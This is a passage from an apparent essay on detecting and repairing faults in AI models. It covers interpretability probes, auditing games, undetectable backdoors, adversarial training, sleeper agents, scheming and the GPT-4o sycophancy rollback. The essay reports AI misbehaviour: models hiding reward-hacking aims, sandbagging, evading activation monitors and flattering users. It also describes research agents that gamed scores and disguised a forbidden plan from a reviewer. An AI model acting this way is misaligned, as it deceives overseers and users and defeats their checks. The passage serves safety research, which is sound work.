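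Pope's reply about optimization did not address what happens if optimization goes wrong in a way that the developer's tests miss. Inspecting the model's weights could help in that case if it exposes faults that other methods do not, and researchers have begun to measure how often it does.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token, each layer produces a vector h, which is a list of possibly thousands of numbers called activations. Most methods of reading a model start from such a vector.

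A probe is a small classifier that reads a property, such as deception, from the activations. Researchers build the simplest kind, a linear probe, as follows:

1. They run the model on examples that people have labelled as having the property or lacking it, and record h at a chosen layer each time.
2. They search for a vector w and a single number b that best separate the two groups by the score w·h + b.
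3. They compute this score for each new input and treat a result above zero as a sign of the property.

To compute w·h, each activation is multiplied by the matching number in w and the products are added. Suppose h has only three numbers, w is (1.5, 0.5, −2) and b is −1. For an input with h = (2, −1, 0.5), the products are 3, −0.5 and −1, which add up to 1.5. Adding b gives a score of 0.5, so the probe flags the input. For h = (1, 2, 1), the products are 1.5, 1 and −2, which gives a score of −0.5, so the probe does not flag it.

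A probe needs so little computation that a developer can apply one to every conversation. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work that used probes to detect misbehaviour in models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. However, what a probe detects depends heavily on its examples. If all the deceptive examples were about money, the probe might detect talk of money instead of deception. A high score also shows only that h contains information about the property, not that the model uses that information.

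Sparse autoencoders do not need labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that approximates h as a weighted sum, f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, of a few directions from a large learned set. Each d is a direction, and each f is a non-negative number that measures how active the corresponding "feature" is. Training minimizes the squared difference between h and this sum, plus a penalty, λ(f₁ + f₂ + …), that pushes most of the f values to zero. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

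Suppose that h is (3, 4.1), λ is 0.1, and the stock contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two directions reproduce h exactly with strengths of 3 and 4.1, for a penalty of 0.71. The third direction, with a strength of 5, gives (3, 4), which has a squared error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.5. This total of 0.51 is lower than 0.71, so training favours the description with one feature.

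Researchers, or another language model, then label each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly, for example "criticism of government". The label is a guess, and the features may not be the units the model computes with.

In activation steering, researchers change the activations h while a model runs. To steer it towards honesty, they average h over honest answers and over dishonest answers, then subtract the second average from the first to get a vector v. They then replace h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change. If the averages are (2, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), v is (1, −1, 0), so steering h = (0.5, 2, 1) with α = 2 gives (2.5, 0, 1). If the model's answers change as expected, the researchers have evidence that this direction influences its behaviour, which a probe alone cannot provide. Researchers have also used steering to suppress a model's recognition that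 it is being tested.

### Audits of models with planted faults

Researchers measure how much these methods help by running auditing games. They train a hidden fault into a model, then ask auditors to find it without being told what it is.

In March 2025 Sam Marks, who had commented on Byrnes's post, and colleagues at Anthropic published "Auditing language models for hidden objectives". They had trained a model to seek high scores from its reward model, the automatic scorer that stands in for human raters during training, by exploiting the scorer's biases. For example, the model added chocolate to unsuitable recipes because it had learned from invented documents that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The researchers also trained it to conceal this aim.

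Three teams received the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim, using sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the data. A fourth team failed with only black-box access, which let it send inputs and read outputs. Four teams are too few for a firm conclusion. The fourth team also lacked both the weights and the training data, so it is unclear which mattered more. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a later game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

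To collect more data, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It examined 56 altered copies of Llama, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of training the model to have the behaviour and two ways of training it not to confess to it. After a fixed amount of work, the investigator made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each copy with each set of tools.

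With ordinary chat access, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box methods in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts. The first made the model under investigation continue raw text, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. The second made it write the user's next message (53.2%), and the third made it finish an answer whose opening words were already written (51.6%).

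The tools that used activations did less well. They helped most with copies that had learned their behaviour from documents and had received the weaker training against confession, where five such tools averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On copies with the stronger training, the investigator's success rate was 3 to 4 percentage points lower with the tools than with chat alone. The researchers had trained those copies only to stop admitting their behaviour in conversation, so optimization may make a model harder to audit through its activations even when nobody intends it to.

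Steering towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%. Steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the investigator pursued these false leads. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, with some exceptions. One copy had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The investigator found it in only 1 of 16 runs by chat alone and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, because features related to regulation and criticism of government led it to ask the right questions. But two of the black-box tools led to success in 15 runs.

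In another case, the investigator failed to use helpful evidence from the sparse autoencoder. The copy cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the tests. Some of the autoencoder's features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. A more capable investigator might have made better use of the same evidence.

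Black-box methods can also look good only because a model describes itself truthfully. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by training 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one task, a copy was given ten facts about a car and decided whether to buy it, using a rule that depended on one to four of those facts. Some copies learned to explain their rule correctly, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation. An AI agent saw ten of a copy's decisions, sometimes with one extra source of information, and predicted the rest. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

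| Information available to the agent | No trained explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Decisions and the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Decisions and a sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |

Relevance patching uses gradients to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the decision. It improved accuracy even when the model's explanation was false, but by less than 4 percentage points. The sparse autoencoder did not help. In a separate check, gradient methods distinguished the facts in the rule from the irrelevant ones fairly well, while sparse autoencoders did no better than chance. As with probes, a method can detect that a model represents a fact without revealing whether the fact affects its decision. An AI research agent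 then tried 78 variations over about 25 hours and improved accuracy by only another 1 or 2 points.

Zhong and colleagues also proved that any such tool can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √(I/2), where I is the information the tool's output adds about a new decision, beyond what the agent can already learn from the new input, the earlier decisions and the model's explanation. If I is 0.02 nats, the gain is at most 0.1, or 10 percentage points. If the model's behaviour and explanations already reveal everything relevant, I is zero and the tool adds nothing. Reading a model's internals is therefore most valuable when the model's own account is missing or false, as it would be if a misaligned model were hiding its aims.

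*Would this change your answer?* (2026), which used a similar method to evaluate interpretability tools, notes that it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours may be easier to find, because narrow training changes a small and fairly interpretable part of what a model represents. If so, the modest gains in these experiments could overstate how much the same tools would help with faults that nobody planted.

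A newer tool, the Jacobian lens, came too late for either benchmark. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used it to translate activations into words that a model is disposed to say. For each layer, they calculated how a small change to the activations would affect the model's final activations, at the same token and all later ones, and averaged the effect over a thousand prompts to get a grid of numbers, J. Multiplying the layer's activations, h, by J and applying the model's usual last step produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens roughly describe h.

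In safety tests, the lens returned words such as "leverage" and "panic" even when the model's output did not express those ideas. It sometimes also returned "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognized the test. When the researchers removed the corresponding representations, the model sometimes showed new malicious tendencies. The lens also returned "reward" and "bias" for a model trained to exploit a scorer's biases, and "secretly" and "trick" for one disposed to write malicious code. These results are promising, but researchers had deliberately introduced both faults, so the examples do not show how often the lens would expose a fault that nobody suspected.

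The lens works only for concepts that correspond to a single token, although Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer phrases. Its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It also leaves out most of what the model represents. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares the part the lens captures to thoughts that people can put into words, as opposed to brain activity that controls posture or breathing. When researchers suppress this part, a model can still write fluently and make many inferences, so a fault in the model's automatic processing might not appear in the lens.

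### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Better tools may improve on these results, but no practical inspection could find certain hidden behaviours. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagined a bank that hires a dishonest company to train a model for deciding loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, which lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last few digits of the amount requested. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved two results about whether the bank could find out.

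A company that supplies a model to a bank can plant a backdoor in it, whatever the model, if the bank has only black-box access. Without the backdoor's secret key, no efficient method will find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as most cryptographers believe.

The white-box result is stronger but covers fewer models. Even with the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training, the bank cannot efficiently distinguish the altered model from an honestly trained one. The proof covers classifiers that use random Fourier features, a method that transforms the input with randomly chosen waves and learns only how to combine the results. It also covers simple neural networks with one layer of randomly chosen units. For random Fourier features, the proof relies on the difficulty of certain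 problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the neural networks, it relies on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a large random network of connections.

Many post-quantum ciphers rely on lattice problems too. AI developers do not have security reductions for their safeguards, but a saboteur can have one for a backdoor. The same mathematics that protects a message from an eavesdropper then hides the backdoor from the person inspecting the model.

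The white-box theorem does not cover modern language models, whose developers train all the layers, and it does not imply that ordinary training creates undetectable backdoors by accident. Some defences also remain possible. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and require proof that the company had followed the agreed procedure. If the bank knew roughly how large the company's changes to an application would be, it could also mask them by adding random noise to every input.

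Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that attackers cannot get the same protection if they can influence training only through the labels of some examples. If training teaches a model to recognize a trigger from labelled examples, a defender who knows the training procedure and has as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run it again to get a detector. If the trigger is too well disguised for any efficient method to learn from examples, the model cannot learn it either, and the backdoor does not work.

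Kaneko tested this on four language models with between 7 and 9 billion weights, using triggers that depended on a secret key. When the trigger was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the trigger rose together. When it was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. However, access to the weights does not automatically give the defender labelled examples of the trigger. The result also does not apply to an attacker who writes a backdoor directly into the weights or controls the random numbers used in training.

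Attackers, and perhaps models themselves, can also evade monitors that read activations by producing activations that look harmless.

### Who has the access

Anyone can read the AES specification and try to break the cipher, but outsiders can inspect a closed AI model only as far as its developer allows. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) gives the example of an imaginary AI assistant that starts steering a financial firm's clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer can check whether someone tampered with the training data. The firm can examine its own logs, instructions and stored documents, but not the weights. A regulator brought in afterwards may see only the assistant's inputs and outputs, and so must be less confident about the cause.

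Outside evaluators often have little more than the regulator. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that developers often restrict them to black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. The evaluators may also get little technical information and only days to do their work. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

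| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send inputs and read outputs | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see the probabilities of possible outputs and some activations, and retrain on chosen data | Substantial | A significant increase in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access to activations and gradients, and retraining with a chosen measure of error | Comprehensive | A dramatic increase in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

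Developers have reasons to be cautious about granting access. Output probabilities can reveal a model's size and structure to a competitor, and deeper access could help someone steal the weights. Preparing secure access also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could work at the developer's offices or run white-box tools through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

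The *AuditBench* results suggest that some easier changes would also help. Its best tools worked without activations but required control over how the model received its input, such as choosing the opening words of an answer. Public chat services often do not allow this, but a developer could offer it to evaluators without exposing the weights. The results come from planted behaviours and may not hold for others.

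*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing whole AI companies instead of only their models. Auditors would have secure access to model internals, training processes, governance records and staff. They would also examine models that the company uses only internally, and their findings would lapse when important assumptions behind them no longer held. Of the four proposed levels of assurance, the paper recommends the lowest, which matches the best current practice, as a starting point for all developers of the most capable models. It recommends that the leading companies soon reach the second level, which would give auditors more confidential information and make them less dependent on the company's own statements. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet technically or organizationally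 feasible.

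## Retraining a model against known failures

A developer can try to train a fault out of a model without first learning what caused it, which cipher designers could not do with a cipher. But retraining is useful only if the model then behaves well on inputs the developer did not think to include in the training data.

### The repair loop

Retraining against a known fault usually goes like this:

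1. The developer collects inputs on which the model misbehaves, from user reports, from people hired to attack it or from an automatic search.
2. For each input, the developer writes or generates the response the model should have given, and often mixes in ordinary examples so that the model keeps its other abilities.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the weights until the model gives responses like these.
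4. The developer tests the new model on fresh inputs and returns to step 1 with any failures that remain.

Suppose a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked neutrally, but switches to Sydney whenever a user insists on it. The developer can ask the model many factual questions without stating an opinion, keep the correct answers, and train the model to give the same answers when a user states a wrong belief. The test in step 4 needs different questions, because a model that had only memorized the corrected answers would pass a test on the old ones.

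### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which means retraining a model on inputs chosen to make it fail, puts an automatic attacker inside this loop. Researchers developed it largely on image classifiers, models that assign a label such as "cat" to a picture. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a single formula:

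min over θ of E₍x,y₎∼D [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, given as a list of pixel values, and y is its correct label. The attacker adds a change δ to the image, and S is the set of allowed changes, normally ones too small for a person to notice. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is, and θ stands for the model's weights. The maximum inside the brackets represents the attacker's task of finding the allowed change that makes the loss largest. E averages this largest loss over images and labels drawn from D, the whole population of images the model has to handle. The minimum represents the developer's task of choosing the weights that make this average smallest.

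A classifier for two-pixel pictures illustrates both tasks. It multiplies the pixel values by weights of 3 and −4, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. A cat picture with values 0.6 and 0.4 scores 0.2, which is correct. If the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.05, the most damaging change gives values of 0.55 and 0.45, which score −0.15. The developer then trains on the changed picture. The score rises fastest if each weight moves in proportion to its pixel, so the developer adds half of each changed pixel value to the matching weight, giving 3.275 and −3.775. The original picture now scores 0.455, and the worst allowed change lowers that to about 0.10, so the answer stays correct.

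Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. The usual rule lets the attacker change each number by at most 8/255 of its range, about 3%. Changes this small are hard to see, but thousands of them can have a large effect when they all push the output in the same direction.

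Nobody can calculate the worst change exactly for a large model. The standard approximation, projected gradient descent (PGD), computes how the loss varies with each pixel value and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss. It then pulls back any pixel that has gone past the limit, and repeats. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the usual ten steps take nine times as much compute as ordinary training.

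To check whether PGD was missing worse adversarial examples, Mądry and colleagues ran it on individual images from 100,000 random starting points. The final losses were all similar, though they accepted that isolated worse cases might exist. They conjectured that a model that resists PGD will resist any attack that uses only gradients, and likened this to the way cryptographers assume an attacker with limited computing power. But a security reduction shows that breaking a cipher would require solving a problem that many mathematicians have failed to solve, whereas this conjecture relied on one team's failure to find a better attack.

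### The record on image classifiers

Image classifiers are a good test of the AI developer's advantages because their defenders had all of them. They could inspect every weight, retrain as often as their budgets allowed, test against any number of attacked images and choose their training data. They also had an unusually clear goal. However, the attacker also gets the weights under the standard rules, so the results don't measure what a company gains by keeping its weights secret. That gain can be substantial. The best CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues trained correctly classified 46% of attacked images when the attacker had its weights, and more than 64% under weaker attacks made without them.

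Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher known for breaking published defences, described the following years to alignment researchers in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk from around 2024. He showed them a photograph of a cat that a classifier had labelled correctly with 88% confidence. After changes that people could barely see, the classifier labelled it guacamole with 99% confidence.

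Carlini stressed that such failures are almost trivial to find. Training uses gradients to change the weights so that the loss falls, and an attack uses them to change the input so that the loss rises. "If you can train your model, you can attack your model," he said. This surprised him, because people have no comparable method for ordinary compiled software and must hunt for bugs one at a time. Defenders of image classifiers could find their own mistakes far more easily than most security engineers can. By his count, researchers wrote about 9,000 papers in ten years and still made very little progress.

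Many researchers who proposed defences also tested them badly. Carlini described one defence, presented at a leading security conference, that classified 92% of ordinary images correctly. When he ran its inventors' own attack on a sample of images, accuracy rose to 100%, so they should have noticed that something was wrong with the attack. He changed one character of the code to reverse the direction of the search, and accuracy fell to 5%.

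RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, guards against this by running the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack, on every entry. It also records the result of any stronger attack that researchers find. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results as of April 2026.

| Model | Year | Ordinary images correct (%) | Attacked images correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | – | 94.78 | 0.0 |
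| Mądry and colleagues | 2017 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| Best entry from 2020 | 2020 | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| Best entry from 2023 | 2023 | 93.27 | 71.07 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 2024 | 93.68 | 73.71 |

Adversarial training clearly works, raising accuracy under attack from zero to almost three-quarters. But progress has slowed. The best score rose by about 22 percentage points between 2017 and 2020 and by only 8 in the next four years. Carlini said in a talk that progress had plateaued, which slightly overstates the slowdown. The ranking has no entry from after 2024, but researchers may have moved on to language models rather than tried and failed to improve the score.

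Some entries show that a developer's confidence in a defense is weak evidence that it works. Four defended models score below 2% under attack, two of them from papers at major conferences and two from 2020 preprints. Even a model near the top fell from 75.28% to 73.10% when evaluators adapted the attack to an extra component its designers had added.

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing power would eliminate the remaining failures. They trained many classifiers and fitted a formula for the loss with three parts. One part shrinks as the model grows, another shrinks as it trains on more images, and the last never goes away. The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Reaching that level with present methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. Their best model used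 roughly a billionth of that computation, even though it trained on 300 million artificial images.

They also showed attacked images to people, who labelled about 90% correctly. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had altered the picture so much that the original label no longer fitted. Classifiers should therefore be measured against human performance rather than a perfect score, which narrows the best classifier's gap from 26 points to about 16. The human study was small, but it makes the record look somewhat better than Carlini's account does.

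Making a model more accurate under attack also makes it less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 98 defended CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench with the best undefended model, which gets 99.5% of ordinary images right. The defended models averaged 12 points lower. Part of that gap comes from their older designs, but they still trailed undefended models of the same or similar design by 7.6 points. Longer training does not necessarily help. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes "robust overfitting", in which accuracy on new attacked images peaks partway through adversarial training and then falls as training continues.

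### The move to language models

Carlini expected language models to be harder to attack than image classifiers. An image defence succeeds if the model still gives the original label, but nobody has a mathematical function that equals 1 when a reply explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Gradient methods also need a measure that changes smoothly. Attackers therefore often search for prompts that make the model likely to begin its reply with words such as "Sure, here is how to build a bomb". If this search fails, a different prompt may still get the instructions. Text is also harder to search because a word can't be changed by a small amount, as a pixel's brightness can.

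A questioner suggested that text might be easier to defend than images, since a prompt contains far fewer numbers. Carlini agreed that it might, but his main worry was that nobody would be able to tell. He said he could check an image defence in two days, but he did not think anyone knew how to do the same for a language model. *Position* (2025), which claims in its subtitle that research on attacking and defending language models "is not making any progress", likewise argues that the problems in this research are less clearly defined than the older ones, harder to solve and harder to evaluate.

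This weakens the repair loop at step 4. A developer can retrain a language model until it refuses every known jailbreak, but has no dependable way to measure how many others remain. Cryptographers face the same uncertainty and deal with it by leaving a new cipher open to public attack for years. AI developers usually release a new model much sooner.

### Why a fix may not generalize

Many different behaviours can fit the same training examples. Suppose that whether a model misbehaves depends on five yes-or-no features of its situation, such as whether the user is asking about code. Five features give 32 possible situations, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible rules for when the model misbehaves. If the developer's examples cover 20 of the situations, they don't determine what the model does in the other 12. This means 2¹² = 4,096 rules fit the examples perfectly, and only one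 of them makes the model behave well in every situation.

Gradient descent tends to find the simpler of these rules. "Never misbehave" is very simple, which helps explain why many repairs carry over to new cases. But "misbehave only when writing code" is also simple, and if the model started out with the fault, learning that rule may require a smaller change to the weights than learning never to misbehave.

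*Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models that had become misaligned on other subjects after learning to write insecure code. It tested the effect of training them on increasing numbers of examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. Misaligned answers on standard tests became less common as the number of examples grew, but when the instructions at the start of the conversation concerned coding, misaligned answers persisted even after the longest training. A second source of harmless examples produced the same pattern, so a peculiarity of the first set is unlikely to explain it. A developer who ran only the standard tests would have wrongly concluded that the retraining had worked.

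Backdoors are an extreme case. The best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), tested whether safety training could remove backdoors that researchers had planted in language models. Some survived training on good examples, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), which reviews this work, adds that adversarial training may teach a model to recognize the backdoor's trigger more precisely instead of removing the behaviour.

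An imaginary case shows why. A model sabotages code whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase, and sometimes when it contains a similar one. Attackers working for the developer find some of the similar phrases, and the developer trains the model to write good code in response to them. The model can learn to do this either by giving up sabotage altogether or by sabotaging code only when it sees the exact phrase. The developer can't tell which it has learned from tests that don't include that phrase.

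*Sleeper Agents* shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but that backdoor was planted deliberately, so the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training creates one. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* reports that further training on new tasks sometimes erased an AI agent's backdoor, and in other cases weakened it, rerouted it or left it intact.

A model can learn the wrong rule even from harmless examples. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that models gave unsafe, discriminatory or privacy-violating answers after training on responses that were appropriate in their original context. For example, a doctor may properly discuss a patient's diagnosis with a colleague, but a model trained on such conversations might reveal a diagnosis to a stranger. Developers would not catch this problem by checking each example separately.

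Developers have also tried to train away scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims while appearing to cooperate. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, reported on models they had trained to reason about general written rules against covert action before acting. The models took covert actions much less often afterwards, though they did not stop entirely. Encouragingly, the improvement carried over to situations unlike those used in training. However, the models sometimes recognized that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may have been limited to tests.

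### Automating the repair

The most thorough evidence that retraining can generalize comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). AI agents ran the whole loop on ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief), compliance with jailbreaks, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel and shared their findings.

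Each agent studied earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it. After another AI system approved the code, the agent retrained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five standard tests, and the agent used the scores to plan its next attempt. The agent could repeat this cycle for up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, so most of their methods used the faulty model's own responses.

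The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved, (new − old)/(1 − old). Raising a model from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, scored 50%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards progress on every test. Shares of 80%, 50% and 20% give about 43%, but if any share is zero, the overall score is zero. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

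For all ten faults, the top-ranked method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and appeared in almost all the trials with Petri, an automated auditor that tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. But when the agents had only one test to improve, the result did not generalize. This fits the counting argument above, because a more varied set of tests eliminates more of the wrong rules.

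Retraining can close part of a gap without fixing the fault. In two comparisons on sycophancy, for example, the complete system closed 23% and 29% of the gap. An attacker who needs only one success would still have many failures to exploit.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. On all seven faults for which people submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents reported the best of about 150 attempts. But testing and revising ideas with agents has become cheap, at about $4 an hour to run an agent, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

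In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, using only 2,400 examples, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. But Sonnet had been optimizing that score, which covered only the ten faults, so the gap between the two models may be wider in other respects.

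Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others imitated the format of the tests in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating, but they note that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

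All of this depends on having a test for the fault. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have no score to improve if a fault is too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that each round of testing and retraining would take much longer for faults that emerge only over days of work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is more concerned with research that people cannot easily check. It argues that even honest agents could make systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice, which would leave developers confident in a model that is not aligned. Automation has therefore made known faults much easier to reduce, but has helped much less with faults that nobody has identified.

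### Attackers and the formation of values

Pope would object to using image classifiers as evidence about alignment. The classifiers were tested on the worst inputs an attacker could find, whereas his argument about a training method that works 99% of the time concerned the values a model acquires. He wrote in 2023 that good values cannot require perfect resistance to attack, because people don't have it either. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could make almost any decent person act badly. To him, the important question was whether a person or an AI steers away from such situations, and he expected this to be much easier to achieve in a model than immunity to every attack.

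The RobustBench figures partly support him. The undefended classifier gets almost 95% of ordinary images right and every attacked image wrong, so a system that is reliable in normal use can still fail completely under attack. The classifier's failures under attack are not evidence that training usually gives models bad values.

Carlini anticipated this objection. He said he studied attackers partly because they give a good estimate of the worst case, since a model that an attacker cannot make fail will not fail by chance either. That is right, but an attacker's success does not show that the model would fail by chance. The attacker may easily find an input that would never come up otherwise, as in Yudkowsky's example of the program that accepts a kilobyte of input.

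Worst-case errors can matter even without an attacker, however, because training itself can find them. The reward model that scores a language model's answers is open to the same kinds of error as an image classifier, and gradient descent pushes the language model towards behaviour that scores highly, including behaviour that scores too highly. This resembles the attacker's half of the adversarial-training formula, although nobody intends any harm. Pope himself warned that developers do not know the exact shape of such learned rewards. They can limit the damage by stopping training early or by retraining the reward model as the language model changes.

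Attacks can also reveal what a model has learned. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that the enormous gap between how people and classifiers perform under attack points to a fundamental difference in how they make decisions. If a classifier can recognize cats by patterns that people do not use, a language model might recognize honesty by such patterns too, and agree with its developer only on familiar cases. The comparison is suggestive at best, since researchers have shown this difference for pictures but not for values.

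The experiments in *Conditional misalignment* are harder for Pope to dismiss, because the models failed without an attacker. An ordinary instruction about coding was enough to bring back behaviour that the repair seemed to have removed. But those models had first learned from insecure code, so the experiments show that a repair can leave bad behaviour behind, but not how often normal training would produce such behaviour.

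## Rolling back or withdrawing a deployed model

A developer can often withdraw a faulty model much faster than it can repair one. If the model runs on the developer's own machines, the developer can switch every user to an older model by loading the older weights, without the long wait involved in replacing a cipher.

To fix a fault by rolling back to an older version of a model, the developer must have kept that version with its instructions and filters, and must have enough processors to serve it to everyone. The older version must also lack the fault, so rolling back won't help if both versions inherited it from the same early stage of training. Someone has to notice the fault first, and the company has to be willing to give up whatever the new version did better.

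### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, it had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

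The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for illustration, that the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.58. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

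Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good.

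The trial could not easily have exposed the model's flattery, because people tend to like being flattered. The full release exposed it within three days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A rarer or less obvious fault would probably have lasted longer.

OpenAI had more trouble withdrawing GPT-4o altogether. In August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed the older model from ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who regarded GPT-4o as a friend, and within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to it again. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

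The August episode shows that users can become attached to a particular model and that a company may listen to them. OpenAI was replacing an old product, so the episode doesn't show that it would have yielded to users if the model had been seriously dangerous. User pressure to keep a model is likely to be strongest when users enjoy the fault.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic shut down Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 because the US government left it little choice. It had released Fable 5 on 9 June alongside Claude Mythos 5, which shares the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

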